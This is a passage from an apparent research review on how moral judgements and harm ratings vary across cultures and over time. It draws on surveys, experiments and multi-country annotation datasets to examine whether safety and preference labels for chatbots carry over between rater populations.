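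The broadest evidence on this distinction comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 everyday behaviours in ten situations, such as laughing out loud in a library or kissing in a job interview. Participants rated on a six-point scale how appropriate each of the 150 combinations was. Some also chose whether a person who disapproved would mainly see the behaviour as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense.

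Eriksson and colleagues then divided the societies by whether people there put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, an outlook they call individualistic morality. The two halves agreed closely about what was wrong with each behaviour. For example, kissing in a job interview generally counts as vulgar, and laughing in a library as inconsiderate. Across the 150 combinations, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

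The societies differed in how much these concerns mattered. More individualistic societies were more permissive overall and especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. In the rating formula from the previous section, people everywhere recognise the same parts, but the intercept and weights vary.

Scores for individualistic morality ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point went with an appropriateness rating 0.28 higher on the six-point scale. The predicted gap between the two countries is about 0.9 points, enough for a borderline behaviour to be rated inappropriate in Ethiopia and appropriate in Sweden. The order of the 150 combinations was similar across societies, so populations differ mainly in where they set the threshold for appropriateness. They are most likely to rank behaviours differently when comparing something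 vulgar with something inconsiderate, as when a chatbot developer asks raters to choose between a crude joke and a dismissive reply to someone in distress.

Surveys that use the word "immoral" can be harder to interpret than those that ask about appropriateness, which is a milder notion. Lee, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, gave 524 health professionals in California, urban France and urban China six statements, including "People who use alcohol or other drugs are immoral". Chinese respondents agreed more than the other two groups, who did not differ from each other. But the scale reached only configural invariance (the same factor structure in each group), so the higher Chinese scores could reflect stronger condemnation, a different use of the scale, or both.

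### Which online harms people consider worse

The survey most directly relevant to safety labels asked about harmful posts on Facebook. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, about 200 in each. (Saakyan and colleagues, who list the data under the name Severity, count about 1,400 raters.) The survey described 66 kinds of harm in short scenarios, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects, and each respondent saw a random half of them. For each scenario, respondents stated how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Jiang and colleagues measured severity as the average of the two amounts.

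The countries' rankings of the 66 harms agreed fairly well. Correlations ranged from 0.63, between Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, between India and the Philippines. To allow comparison with preference labels, the last column of the table converts each correlation into the approximate share of pairs of harms that two countries put in the same order. The conversion assumes that the figures are Spearman correlations and that the scores follow a bell curve once suitably rescaled.

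| Country compared with the US | Rank correlation | Pairs of harms in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.88 | 85% |
| Philippines | 0.84 | 83% |
| Turkey | 0.76 | 78% |
| India | 0.75 | 78% |
| Egypt | 0.74 | 77% |
| Indonesia | 0.70 | 76% |
| Vietnam | 0.65 | 73% |

On this estimate, the American and Vietnamese average ratings put roughly a quarter of pairs of harms in opposite order. Some of this disagreement is sampling error, since each harm received only about 100 ratings per country. The right benchmark is the noise ceiling, which here is the correlation between two random halves of one country's sample, adjusted for the halves' smaller size. Jiang and colleagues published their respondents' answers, so anyone can calculate it. The comparison is also demanding because it compares different types of harm, and in theory such comparisons carry over less well than comparisons within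 a type.

The largest disagreements were about specific topics. Sexual content had a median severity rank (1 is the most severe) of 21.5 in Egypt and 43.5 in Vietnam. Regulated goods, such as drugs and firearms, ranked 23 in Vietnam and 48.5 in Egypt. Violence ranked 23 in the United States and 46 in the Philippines. A developer with American labels and a limited budget for new ones could start with topics like these.

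Jiang and colleagues report that countries agreed more about the most and least severe harms than about those in the middle. This is partly arithmetic, since a harm can reach the top or bottom of the overall ranking only if most countries put it there, whereas one in the middle may have ranked high in some countries and low in others. Countries did agree about clickbait, which all of them ranked last or second to last. All of them also placed at least one harm to children or other vulnerable people among the six worst. But posts that sexualise minors were one of the two harms with the widest spread, 45 places between the highest and lowest national rank. Developers may therefore need to check even the topics they regard as beyond argument.

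#### Whether the levels of severity agree

The survey says very little about whether one country considers online harm worse in general than another does. Fines in Turkish lira and US dollars are not comparable, and people differ in how much money they think is a lot. Jiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's answers:

rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer − lowest answer) / (highest answer − lowest answer)

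The formula converts each person's mildest answer to 0 and their harshest to 550,000, so someone who sets fines of 10, 40 and 100 gets the same scores as someone who sets fines of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000. It makes rankings comparable by discarding how high each person's fines were overall, so even a large threshold shift between two countries could be invisible in the scores.

Countries also differ in how steeply severity rises from the mildest harm to the worst. Jiang and colleagues fitted an exponential curve for each country, which put the worst harm at about 2.7 times the severity of the mildest in India, 6.6 times in the United States and 7.5 times in Vietnam. Indians may see less difference between harms. They may also have disagreed more with one another or answered less carefully, since averaging conflicting or random answers flattens the curve in the same way.

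Separate evidence suggests that two countries can rank harms similarly but differ in how severely they judge them. *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, a study of moral judgements in six countries, found that Brazilians judged emotional harm most severely, followed by Romanians and Koreans, then the British. Americans and Chinese were the least severe and did not differ from each other. Brazil and the United States were thus at opposite ends for severity, although their rankings of harms were among the most alike in the Facebook survey. A threshold shift would produce that combination, but the two studies asked about different harms, so the comparison is only a reason to test for such a shift.

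### How judgements change over time

Labels can become outdated in the population that supplied them. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a survey from 2000–2003 that covered 12 of the same behaviours in the same ten situations. Across 22 societies, the average appropriateness rating rose by only 0.03 points over two decades, because larger changes in opposite directions offset each other.

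| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Between the two surveys, crying became 0.9 points more acceptable relative to flirting. If people in 2000 rated flirting above crying by less than 0.9 points, the order has since reversed, and a preference label from that time would now be wrong. The changes were similar across societies, so old labels could go out of date in many countries at once. If the change was steady, labels only a few years old should be affected much less, but two surveys can't show whether it was.

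People became stricter about vulgar behaviour, though Eriksson and colleagues had expected it to become more acceptable as societies grew more individualistic. The researchers suggest that people increasingly see vulgarity as harming others by offending them. If so, people have changed what they count as harm as well as how strictly they judge vulgarity.

*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, a review of research on written language, describes an analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. The words "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more frequent, and some harm-related concepts broadened. "Addiction", for example, became less closely associated with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming. Academic abstracts may not reflect what the public means by these words, and the concepts may have changed differently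 for raters who use another language.

### Response style, translation and stated principles

Some apparent moral differences come from habits of answering, which survey researchers call response styles. Some people tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence), and others prefer the ends of a scale to the middle (extreme responding). If either habit is more common in one country than another, it can look like a difference in values.

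Suppose two populations have the same view of two outputs, one fairly mild and one fairly harmful. On a six-point scale, raters in the first population mark them 2 and 5, while raters in the second, who favor the ends of the scale, mark them 1 and 6. A developer who blocks everything rated 6 will block the more harmful output when using the second population's labels but not the first's. Both populations still rank the outputs in the same order. A difference in response style therefore often looks like a threshold shift. Asking raters which of two responses they prefer avoids most of this problem, but raters can also have habits here, such as choosing whichever response comes first.

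Questionnaire designers try to detect a tendency to agree with any statement by including reversed statements, where agreement lowers the score. In *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020) examined a scale that measures belief in good and evil as real forces. Five of its statements affirm the belief and three deny it, for instance by calling good and evil human constructions. The eight statements did not reach even configural invariance, so the researchers dropped the three reversed ones. The remaining five were comparable enough to support cautious comparisons of averages, with Indonesia and the United States at the top and Germany and Finland at the bottom. But if people in one country agree more readily with any statement, their scores will be higher, and the shorter scale has no reversed statements to detect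 this.

Eriksson and colleagues reduced the effect of acquiescence, the habit of giving uniformly high ratings, by making people choose between principles, such as those about causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's kin. They compared the results with a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each society, they subtracted the average questionnaire rating for loyalty, authority and purity from the average for the other concerns, which cancels acquiescence because it raises both averages equally. The two measures correlated at 0.81 across societies, so acquiescence alone is unlikely to explain the differences between societies. Careless answers could also be a cause, since only about 61% of participants passed the attention check and the pass rate varied widely between societies. But the main results were similar when Eriksson and colleagues excluded everyone who failed.

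Translation is harder to check. Even common words differ somewhat in meaning between languages, as Ke and De Deyne (2024) discuss in *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures*, which compares English and Chinese speakers. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, which was professionally translated into seven languages, Egyptians ranked harassment as relatively mild and Turks ranked it as relatively severe. The two groups may view the same behaviour differently, or the Arabic and Turkish words may bring different behaviour to mind. Translating the words back into English won't settle this, because two words can be each other's best translation and still cover different ranges of cases. Asking about scenarios helps because everyone then judges the same case.

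Even when people describe their principles accurately, their answers may not predict how they judge specific behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues asked participants how relevant each concern was to their judgements and also had them rate specific behaviours. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how much weight each concern carried in each society. Stated and actual weights correlated at 0.84 for inconsiderateness, but only at 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lack of sense. A developer who used a survey of principles to predict how strictly a country would judge vulgar text could therefore be badly wrong. Ratings of specific behaviours are a better guide, though a description like "flirting on a bus" still omits the wording and tone that a rater sees in a chatbot's reply.

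## Experiments on moral judgement and on dividing resources across societies

People's stated principles can be a poor guide to how they judge particular cases, so researchers also run experiments. They describe a case, change one feature, such as whether the person who caused an injury meant to, and measure how much the verdict changes. Repeating this in several societies shows whether the feature shifts verdicts in the same direction everywhere, and by the same amount. In the rating formula for danger and insult, the sign of a weight gives the direction of the shift and its size gives the amount. Two populations whose weights have the same sign but different sizes will agree about many pairs of outputs and disagree about others, and researchers can predict which.

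### How much intention matters

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

Each participant heard four short stories, in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, took someone else's bag or broke a food taboo. Some stories described the act as deliberate and others as an accident, such as mistaking the bag for one's own. The rest left intention out and gave the person a motive either to do the act or to avoid it. Participants then rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

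The odds of a verdict one step harsher were 5 times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, where the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, though with about 32 people per society the study could have missed a modest one. Barrett and colleagues estimate the average effect at 1.62 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between societies. Even in a society two standard deviations below the average, the odds of a harsher judgement would be about 1.8 times as high for deliberate acts.

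As a rough estimate from the model, people who compared the deliberate and accidental versions directly would judge the deliberate one worse about 75% of the time in an average society and 60% of the time in the low one. A majority vote would give the same preference label in both societies, but a reward model trained on individual choices would learn a reward gap of about 1.1 in the average society and 0.4 in the low one.

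Some individual stories show larger differences between societies than the averages do. Participants in all ten societies rated poisoning and theft as the most harmful to the victim, but intention strongly affected judgements of these two stories in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa and had little or no effect among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. The food taboo story varied least between societies, because intention had little effect on judgements of it anywhere.

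Barrett and colleagues also tested five possible excuses for hitting someone. Nearly every society largely excused a person who acted in self-defence or struck someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa judged an attacker much less harshly for insanity or an honest mistake, such as breaking up a fight that was only play, but people on Yasawa did not. No society excused an attacker for sincerely believing that hitting weak people toughens them up.

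Chatbot users often give reasons for their requests too. Someone who asks which medicines are dangerous together may say that she is a nurse, or that she is angry with her husband. The more weight raters put on intention, rather than on what the information could do, the more their ratings of the same answer should differ between the two conversations. Participants in these experiments did not judge such conversations, but the user's stated purpose is an obvious feature to vary when testing whether labels carry over.

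People can understand intention even when it has little effect on their judgements. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They believe catastrophe will follow even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they also understand the role of intention, in incest as in other wrongdoing. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are considering two issues at once, who is to blame and what the act means for society. A rater asked how "bad" something is could be answering either question, which would make the disagreement a construct difference. Asking about blame and damage separately would help to distinguish the two.

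### Sacrificing one person to save five

The largest experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, in ten languages and with at least 200 people per country. Everyone judged three versions:

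- **Switch.** A man can divert the vehicle to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- **Loop.** The side track leads back towards the five, and the vehicle stops only because it hits the one person.
- **Footbridge.** The man can push a large person off a bridge into the vehicle's path.

On average across countries, 81% of participants said that the man should act in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries but the levels varied considerably, which is close to a pure threshold shift. A preference label for which sacrifice is more acceptable would carry over between any two of the countries, at least as a majority vote. An absolute label for whether the man should act would often fail to carry over for Footbridge, because a small difference between countries is enough to reverse a 51% majority.

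Among countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was about the same small size everywhere (a Cohen's h of about 0.10, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied more from country to country. So people everywhere are more reluctant to push someone than to divert a vehicle, but how much more reluctant they are varies by country.

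Small samples can make populations appear to rank scenarios differently when they rank them the same. Awad and colleagues describe an earlier project, Many Labs 2, where participants in two of 19 countries slightly preferred acting in Loop to acting in Switch. Those two countries had a median of only 39 people per scenario. If the true rates of support for acting were 81% in Switch and 72% in Loop, two separate groups of 39 would show the wrong order about one time in six. A developer who finds a reversal with a few dozen raters per country should collect more labels before concluding that the populations disagree.

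A developer who compared only the United States and China would overestimate the difference between East and West and overlook the large differences within Asia. Americans were among the Western participants most willing to sacrifice one person, while Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in Asia.

Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of sacrifice was higher in countries with greater relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. One proposed explanation is that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the difference may come from what people are willing to say, and raters who know that a supervisor will read their labels might answer differently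 from anonymous ones.

#### Using force and intending the death

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man uses personal force, and the victim's death is the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. Greene and colleagues (2009) separated these two factors in an American study and found that personal force matters more when the death is intended. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

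Personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters, but its interaction with intention was clear only in the West. According to the paper's discussion, which the blog Ethical Psychology (2022) reproduces, Western participants showed the interaction in both the speedboat and trolley versions, whether or not they already knew such dilemmas. In the East the evidence was inconclusive in every analysis. In the South it was strong only for the trolley version, and only when the sample included people who knew the dilemmas. The interaction may be absent in these regions or just harder to detect. The results still suggest that two populations can agree on the effect of each feature but differ on their combined effect.

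Bago and colleagues found no strong link between a country's individualism or collectivism and its people's judgements, but Awad and colleagues found a link with relational mobility that remained after they controlled for individualism. Results also differ among small-scale societies. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people in Papua's remote Yalimo valley were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater good, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua. A national index or a label such as "collectivist" is therefore a poor substitute for asking the target population.

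### Dividing rewards

Experiments on fairness usually ask people to divide something real. In the inequity game, an experimenter sets out treats for two children sitting opposite each other. One child, the actor, can accept the allocation or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, ran the game with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Each actor made 16 decisions, half of them about equal shares. In the other half, some actors faced one treat for themselves and four for the other child, and the rest faced the reverse.

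In all seven societies, children came to reject the smaller share more often than an equal one. They began doing so at 4 to 6 years in the United States and Canada but not until about 10 in Mexico. Children in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to refuse the larger share, and they did so several years later. Blake and colleagues caution that children in the other four societies may start to refuse it as adults.

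The universal result may be weak evidence about fairness. A child who gives up one treat so that a rival doesn't get four could be objecting to an unfair division or protecting her own standing, and Blake and colleagues consider both explanations. Refusing the larger share, which varied more across societies, is better evidence of a norm because the child gives up four treats even though the inequality favours her.

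Even this evidence depends on the task, so a finding that children in a country "reject inequality" may not hold when the task changes. *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?*, a review, describes experiments in which children had to allocate a number of items that could not be split equally. American children tended to throw the extra item away, while Ugandan children tended to give it to someone. In Blake and colleagues' game, by contrast, both Ugandan and American children learned to refuse an unequal share that favoured them.

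#### Rewarding work

*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) studied whether children reward whoever contributed more. The 155 participants, aged 4 to 11, came from a German town, a Haiǁom community in Namibia and a Samburu community in Kenya. The Haiǁom traditionally live by foraging and discourage differences in wealth, while Samburu elders control most of the wealth and make many of the decisions.

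Pairs of children used magnetic rods to fish cubes out of tanks, and each cube earned the pair one treat, such as a sweet. In one condition, the experimenters had secretly rigged the tanks so that one child caught nine cubes and the other caught three. In another, both children caught six. In a third, the experimenter did the fishing and assigned nine cubes to one child and three to the other. The experimenter then left the pair alone to divide the 12 treats.

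| Situation | German | Haiǁom | Samburu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught 9 and 3: pairs in which the child with 9 got more than half | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| Caught 9 and 3: median treats for the child with 9 | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Caught 6 each: pairs that split exactly equally | 24 of 26 | 14 of 21 | 6 of 27 |
| Assigned 9 and 3 without work: median treats for the child with 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

German and Haiǁom pairs favoured the more productive child about equally often, but the Germans typically matched the reward to the work, while the Haiǁom gave that child only a little extra. Samburu pairs often divided the treats very unequally but did not reliably favour the child who had caught more. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that Samburu children have little experience of deciding for themselves how to divide things. If so, the splits may reflect who reached the treats first and are weak evidence of what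 these children consider fair.

According to the review of children's sharing, Chinese and German children both gave more to those who had worked more, compared with Kenyan children, so the contrast is not simply between Western countries and the rest. The review also reports that children from different cultures responded to different kinds of need. Children from individualistic cultures were more likely to favour poorer recipients over an equal split, while children from more collectivist cultures gave more to recipients with worse injuries.

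#### Spectators with nothing to gain

*Fairness Across the World*, by Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden, reports the closest experiment, because its participants had no share in the money they were judging, just like a rater who judges a chatbot's pay recommendation. The researchers worked with the Gallup World Poll to recruit more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant decided, as a spectator, whether to redistribute real earnings between two workers. The researchers varied whether luck or performance had determined who earned more, and whether redistribution would shrink the total.

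In most countries, the source of the inequality affected spectators' decisions more than the cost of redistribution did. The amount of inequality they accepted varied widely between and within countries, and the researchers attribute this mainly to different views of fairness.

Across these experiments, people tend to object to receiving less than a peer, treat an equal split as the natural choice when nobody has earned more, and distinguish earned from unearned advantages. They differ on how large a reward extra work deserves, which kinds of need count, and whether someone should refuse an advantage. These differences go beyond the choice between equality and proportionality that questionnaires measure, since the German and Haiǁom children both rewarded work but differed in how much.

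### Easy comparisons and trade-offs

When populations agree on which features make an act worse but weight them differently, a preference label should carry over if every relevant feature favours the same option. A deliberate poisoning is worse than an accidental theft in both outcome and intention, so a population can give intention more or less weight without changing its answer. A deliberate theft and an accidental poisoning are much harder to compare, because people who care mostly about intention may condemn the thief more, while people who care mostly about the outcome may condemn the poisoner more. As with the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, the answer depends on whether the weight a population gives to intention is above or below the break-even point for that pair.

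Suppose that the German and Haiǁom children in the sharing experiment regard their own group's median split as ideal and prefer whichever option is closer to it. Both groups would then say that the child who caught nine cubes should get nine treats rather than three. If the choice were between nine and six, the German children would choose nine, which is their ideal, but the Haiǁom children would choose six, which is closer to their ideal of seven. The two groups would therefore give this second pair opposite fairness labels, even though both believe in rewarding work.

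Chatbot outputs raise the same problem. One reply might help a user write a petty insult about a colleague he says he wants to hurt, while another might mistakenly tell a parent a slightly wrong dose of medicine. Labels on this pair are less likely to carry over than labels on two versions of the medical reply, one with a larger error than the other. A test set of mostly easy pairs would show high agreement but provide little evidence about these cases. Developers should report agreement on trade-offs separately, and they can identify likely trade-offs in advance by having raters score each feature on its own.

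### Different labels from raters who judge alike

Two pools of raters from the same culture can also give different labels. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some dots blue that they had called purple before. They did so even when the researchers told them the mix would change or offered them money to ignore the change.

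The effect extended to moral categories. Participants who reviewed research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones as unethical when clearly unethical proposals became rare. Faces that had looked neutral began to look threatening when threatening faces became rare.

A simple model shows how this could affect safety labels. Suppose that raters score harm from 0 to 10 and draw the line between safe and unsafe at

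line = 3 + 0.4 × average harm of recent items

A pool in Ohio sees many dangerous outputs, with an average harm of 5, and its line between safe and unsafe is at 5. A pool in Manila sees mostly harmless outputs, with an average of 2, and its line is at 3.8. An output with a harm of 4 is labelled safe in Ohio and unsafe in Manila. Both pools use the same rule to set the line from the outputs they see, so if they swapped workloads, their labels would swap too. A developer who saw only the labels could easily mistake this for a cultural difference in thresholds.

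The same process could change labels over time within one pool of annotators. As a chatbot becomes safer, its raters see fewer clearly harmful outputs and may start to reject milder ones. The measured rate of unsafe outputs could then stay constant even as the chatbot improves. Preference labels should be less vulnerable to this, as they should be to other threshold shifts.

A crossed design prevents this problem only if the surrounding items also match. If one pool rates 100 shared outputs among thousands of harmless ones and another rates them among thousands of threats, the comparison is still confounded. Both pools should see the whole set in the same proportions and in random order. Raters who have just spent months moderating violent content may also start with a different threshold for what counts as harmful, so recording their previous work is worthwhile.

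Where a story takes place can have a similar effect. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn an act less when it happened far away or long ago, or when a local authority approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) found this tendency about equally strong in Seoul and Los Angeles, although the two populations explained wrongdoing differently.

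If raters in both cities read about a theft in Los Angeles, the American raters may judge it more harshly because it happened near them. A story set in Seoul could produce the opposite result. Researchers who take all their items from American conversations may therefore conclude that Americans are stricter in general, when both populations are stricter about nearby events. Including items set in each country, or removing place names, would help separate the two explanations.

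### From dilemmas and games to judging text

Few raters will have to judge trolley dilemmas, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that psychologists have misread people's answers to them. Someone who would make the sacrifice need not be a utilitarian, who believes the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Kahane thinks ordinary moral ideas explain these answers better.

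This is a good reason not to treat a country's trolley results as a measure of how its people would balance helpfulness against harm. It is a weaker objection to the narrower finding that the same changes to a story moved verdicts in the same direction in many countries, because that finding doesn't depend on what philosophy people hold or on why the order is so widely shared. Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order to basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) describes that conclusion as unsupported, but a label carries over equally well whether or not Awad and colleagues are right.

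The experiments vary in how closely they resemble labelling. In the moral stories, people judged short descriptions of what others had done, much as raters do. The children's games resemble labelling less, because the children were dividing their own treats with someone they could see. Participants in all the experiments were told the consequences, whereas raters often have to guess them. Two populations of raters with identical values could therefore disagree because they expect different consequences.

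The choice of participants probably makes the differences look too large in one study and too small in another. Hadza foragers and residents of Los Angeles live much more different lives than online raters in Manila and Ohio do, so Barrett and colleagues' results may exaggerate the disagreement between typical rater pools. Awad and colleagues' participants are more like online raters. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave their details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Young, educated internet users in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries are. If so, the results understate how far labels from such people would differ from everyone else's views.

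## Studies in which raters from several countries label the same items

A crossed design, in which raters from several countries label the same items, is the most direct way to test whether labels carry over. PRISM can't be used for this because its participants rated their own conversations, so a gap between countries could come from what people asked. With shared items, researchers can also tell whether raters in one country are stricter throughout or whether raters in different countries disagree about which items are worse.

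### How often five countries agree about hate speech

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts with labels from Australia, the UK, the US, Singapore and South Africa. Of these posts, 980 come from an older, mostly American dataset. The other 600 are Reddit and YouTube comments, 150 from each country except the US, found by searching for groups and insults that local people had named. Five raters from each country labelled every post hateful or not hateful, and the majority vote became that country's label.

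All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. On average, any two countries agreed on 78.8%. The first figure sounds much worse than the last, but they describe the same labels. Five countries make ten pairs, of which six match when the vote is four to one and four match when it is three to two:

0.562 + 0.6 × 0.255 + 0.4 × 0.183 = 0.788

The share of posts that every country labels the same way can only fall as researchers add countries. Agreement between pairs of countries is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to apply one population's labels to another.

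Australia and the UK agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). Countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.66. This is weak evidence that the index would predict agreement elsewhere, because the ten pairs involve only five countries, and Singapore, whose labels differed most from the rest, appears in four of them.

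Lee and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which takes the posts that two countries label differently and checks whether one country is usually stricter. The difference was significant for eight of the ten pairs of countries. A threshold shift could produce this result, but so could greater strictness about a few common topics.

#### How much of the gap is more than chance

Panels of five would sometimes disagree even if nationality made no difference. To measure how often, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two random panels of five without regard to nationality, and compared their majority votes. Over 100,000 repetitions, these mixed panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Average agreement between panels from two different countries was 2.2 points lower, a larger gap than chance would plausibly produce. Agreement between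 Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 standard deviations below the mixed-panel average, while agreement between Australia and the UK was 3.2 above it.

The 2.2 points probably understate the effect of country, because agreement between mixed panels isn't a true noise ceiling. Suppose 90% of people in one country and 30% in another call a post hateful. Two panels of five from the first country agree 98% of the time, and two from the second agree 73% of the time, but a panel from one country agrees with a panel from the other only 17% of the time. If every panel draws equally on both countries, the overall share is 60% and two panels agree 57% of the time. That is far below either country's own ceiling, because the mixed panels already include the disagreement between the countries.

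CREHate does give a lower limit for the true ceiling. Let Q_A and Q_B be the chances that panels from countries A and B call a given post hateful. The average of the two countries' ceilings exceeds the agreement between them by

(Q_A − Q_B)², averaged over all posts

This can't be negative, so the average ceiling for Australia and the UK must be at least about 84%, three points above the mixed panels.

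The ceiling on agreement is probably lower for Singapore and South Africa, the pair that agreed least, because their labels were also the noisiest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 among Singaporeans and 0.35 among South Africans, against 0.41 to 0.46 in the other three countries. A standard model of how opinion varies between posts (a beta distribution) gives ceilings of roughly 79% for Singapore and South Africa and 82% for Australia and the UK. The second estimate must be slightly too low, since Australia and the UK agreed on 83.7%. By this rough calculation, Singapore and South Africa fall five points or slightly more below their ceiling. This shortfall is about half the ten-point gap between them and the pair that agreed most.

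### Regions and moral outlooks

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 online comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

For each region, the researchers divided the agreement among its own raters by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that raters in the region agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but only 1.04 for India and its neighbours and 1.00 for the Sinosphere, which includes China.

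These ratios compare very small numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 with raters from other regions. Two North Americans were only slightly more likely to agree than a North American and someone from elsewhere. Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because they were likely to divide people, so agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher.

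Participants also completed the newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores equality and proportionality separately. Davani and colleagues grouped them by their answers into six clusters, none of which matched a region. In one cluster, whose members cared little about purity and moderately about everything else, the ratio of agreement among members to agreement with outsiders was 1.46, higher than in any region. But the ratio was only 0.75 in the cluster that agreed least with the questionnaire's statements, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another. Recruiting raters by moral outlook is therefore not a dependable substitute for recruiting by region.

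Disagreement within a single country can also be large. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. These shares are small partly because most of the variation came from the prompts, but a rater's profile is still a poor guide to their ratings.

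A trait can also have opposite effects in different tasks. More liberal raters gave the prompts lower harm ratings, whereas McGrath and Haslam found that liberal Americans had broader concepts of harm. McGrath and Haslam's vignettes described people being mistreated or suffering, while the prompts were requests to a chatbot. A developer who corrected for raters' politics based on one task could make the labels worse for the other.

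### Safety labels for chatbot conversations

Ratings of conversations are closer to the labels used to train a reward model. In DICES-990, raters in the US and India judged the safety of 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Saakyan and colleagues count 119 raters, with about 52 for each conversation. If both countries are well represented among the 52, researchers can estimate each country's noise ceiling directly by splitting its raters into random halves, which is much harder with five raters per country. But each person judged an average of about 430 conversations, so one rater's habits could affect the ratings of hundreds of conversations.

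In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar started from an English dataset whose original raters they describe as Western. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot and gave a reason for each label.

| Type of exchange | Unsafe in the original labels | Unsafe in the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives advice reserved for professionals | 36% | 81% |
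| Chatbot agrees with a toxic statement | 49% | 80% |
| Chatbot ignores a risk | 49% | 89% |
| Chatbot expresses a biased opinion | 44% | 99% |
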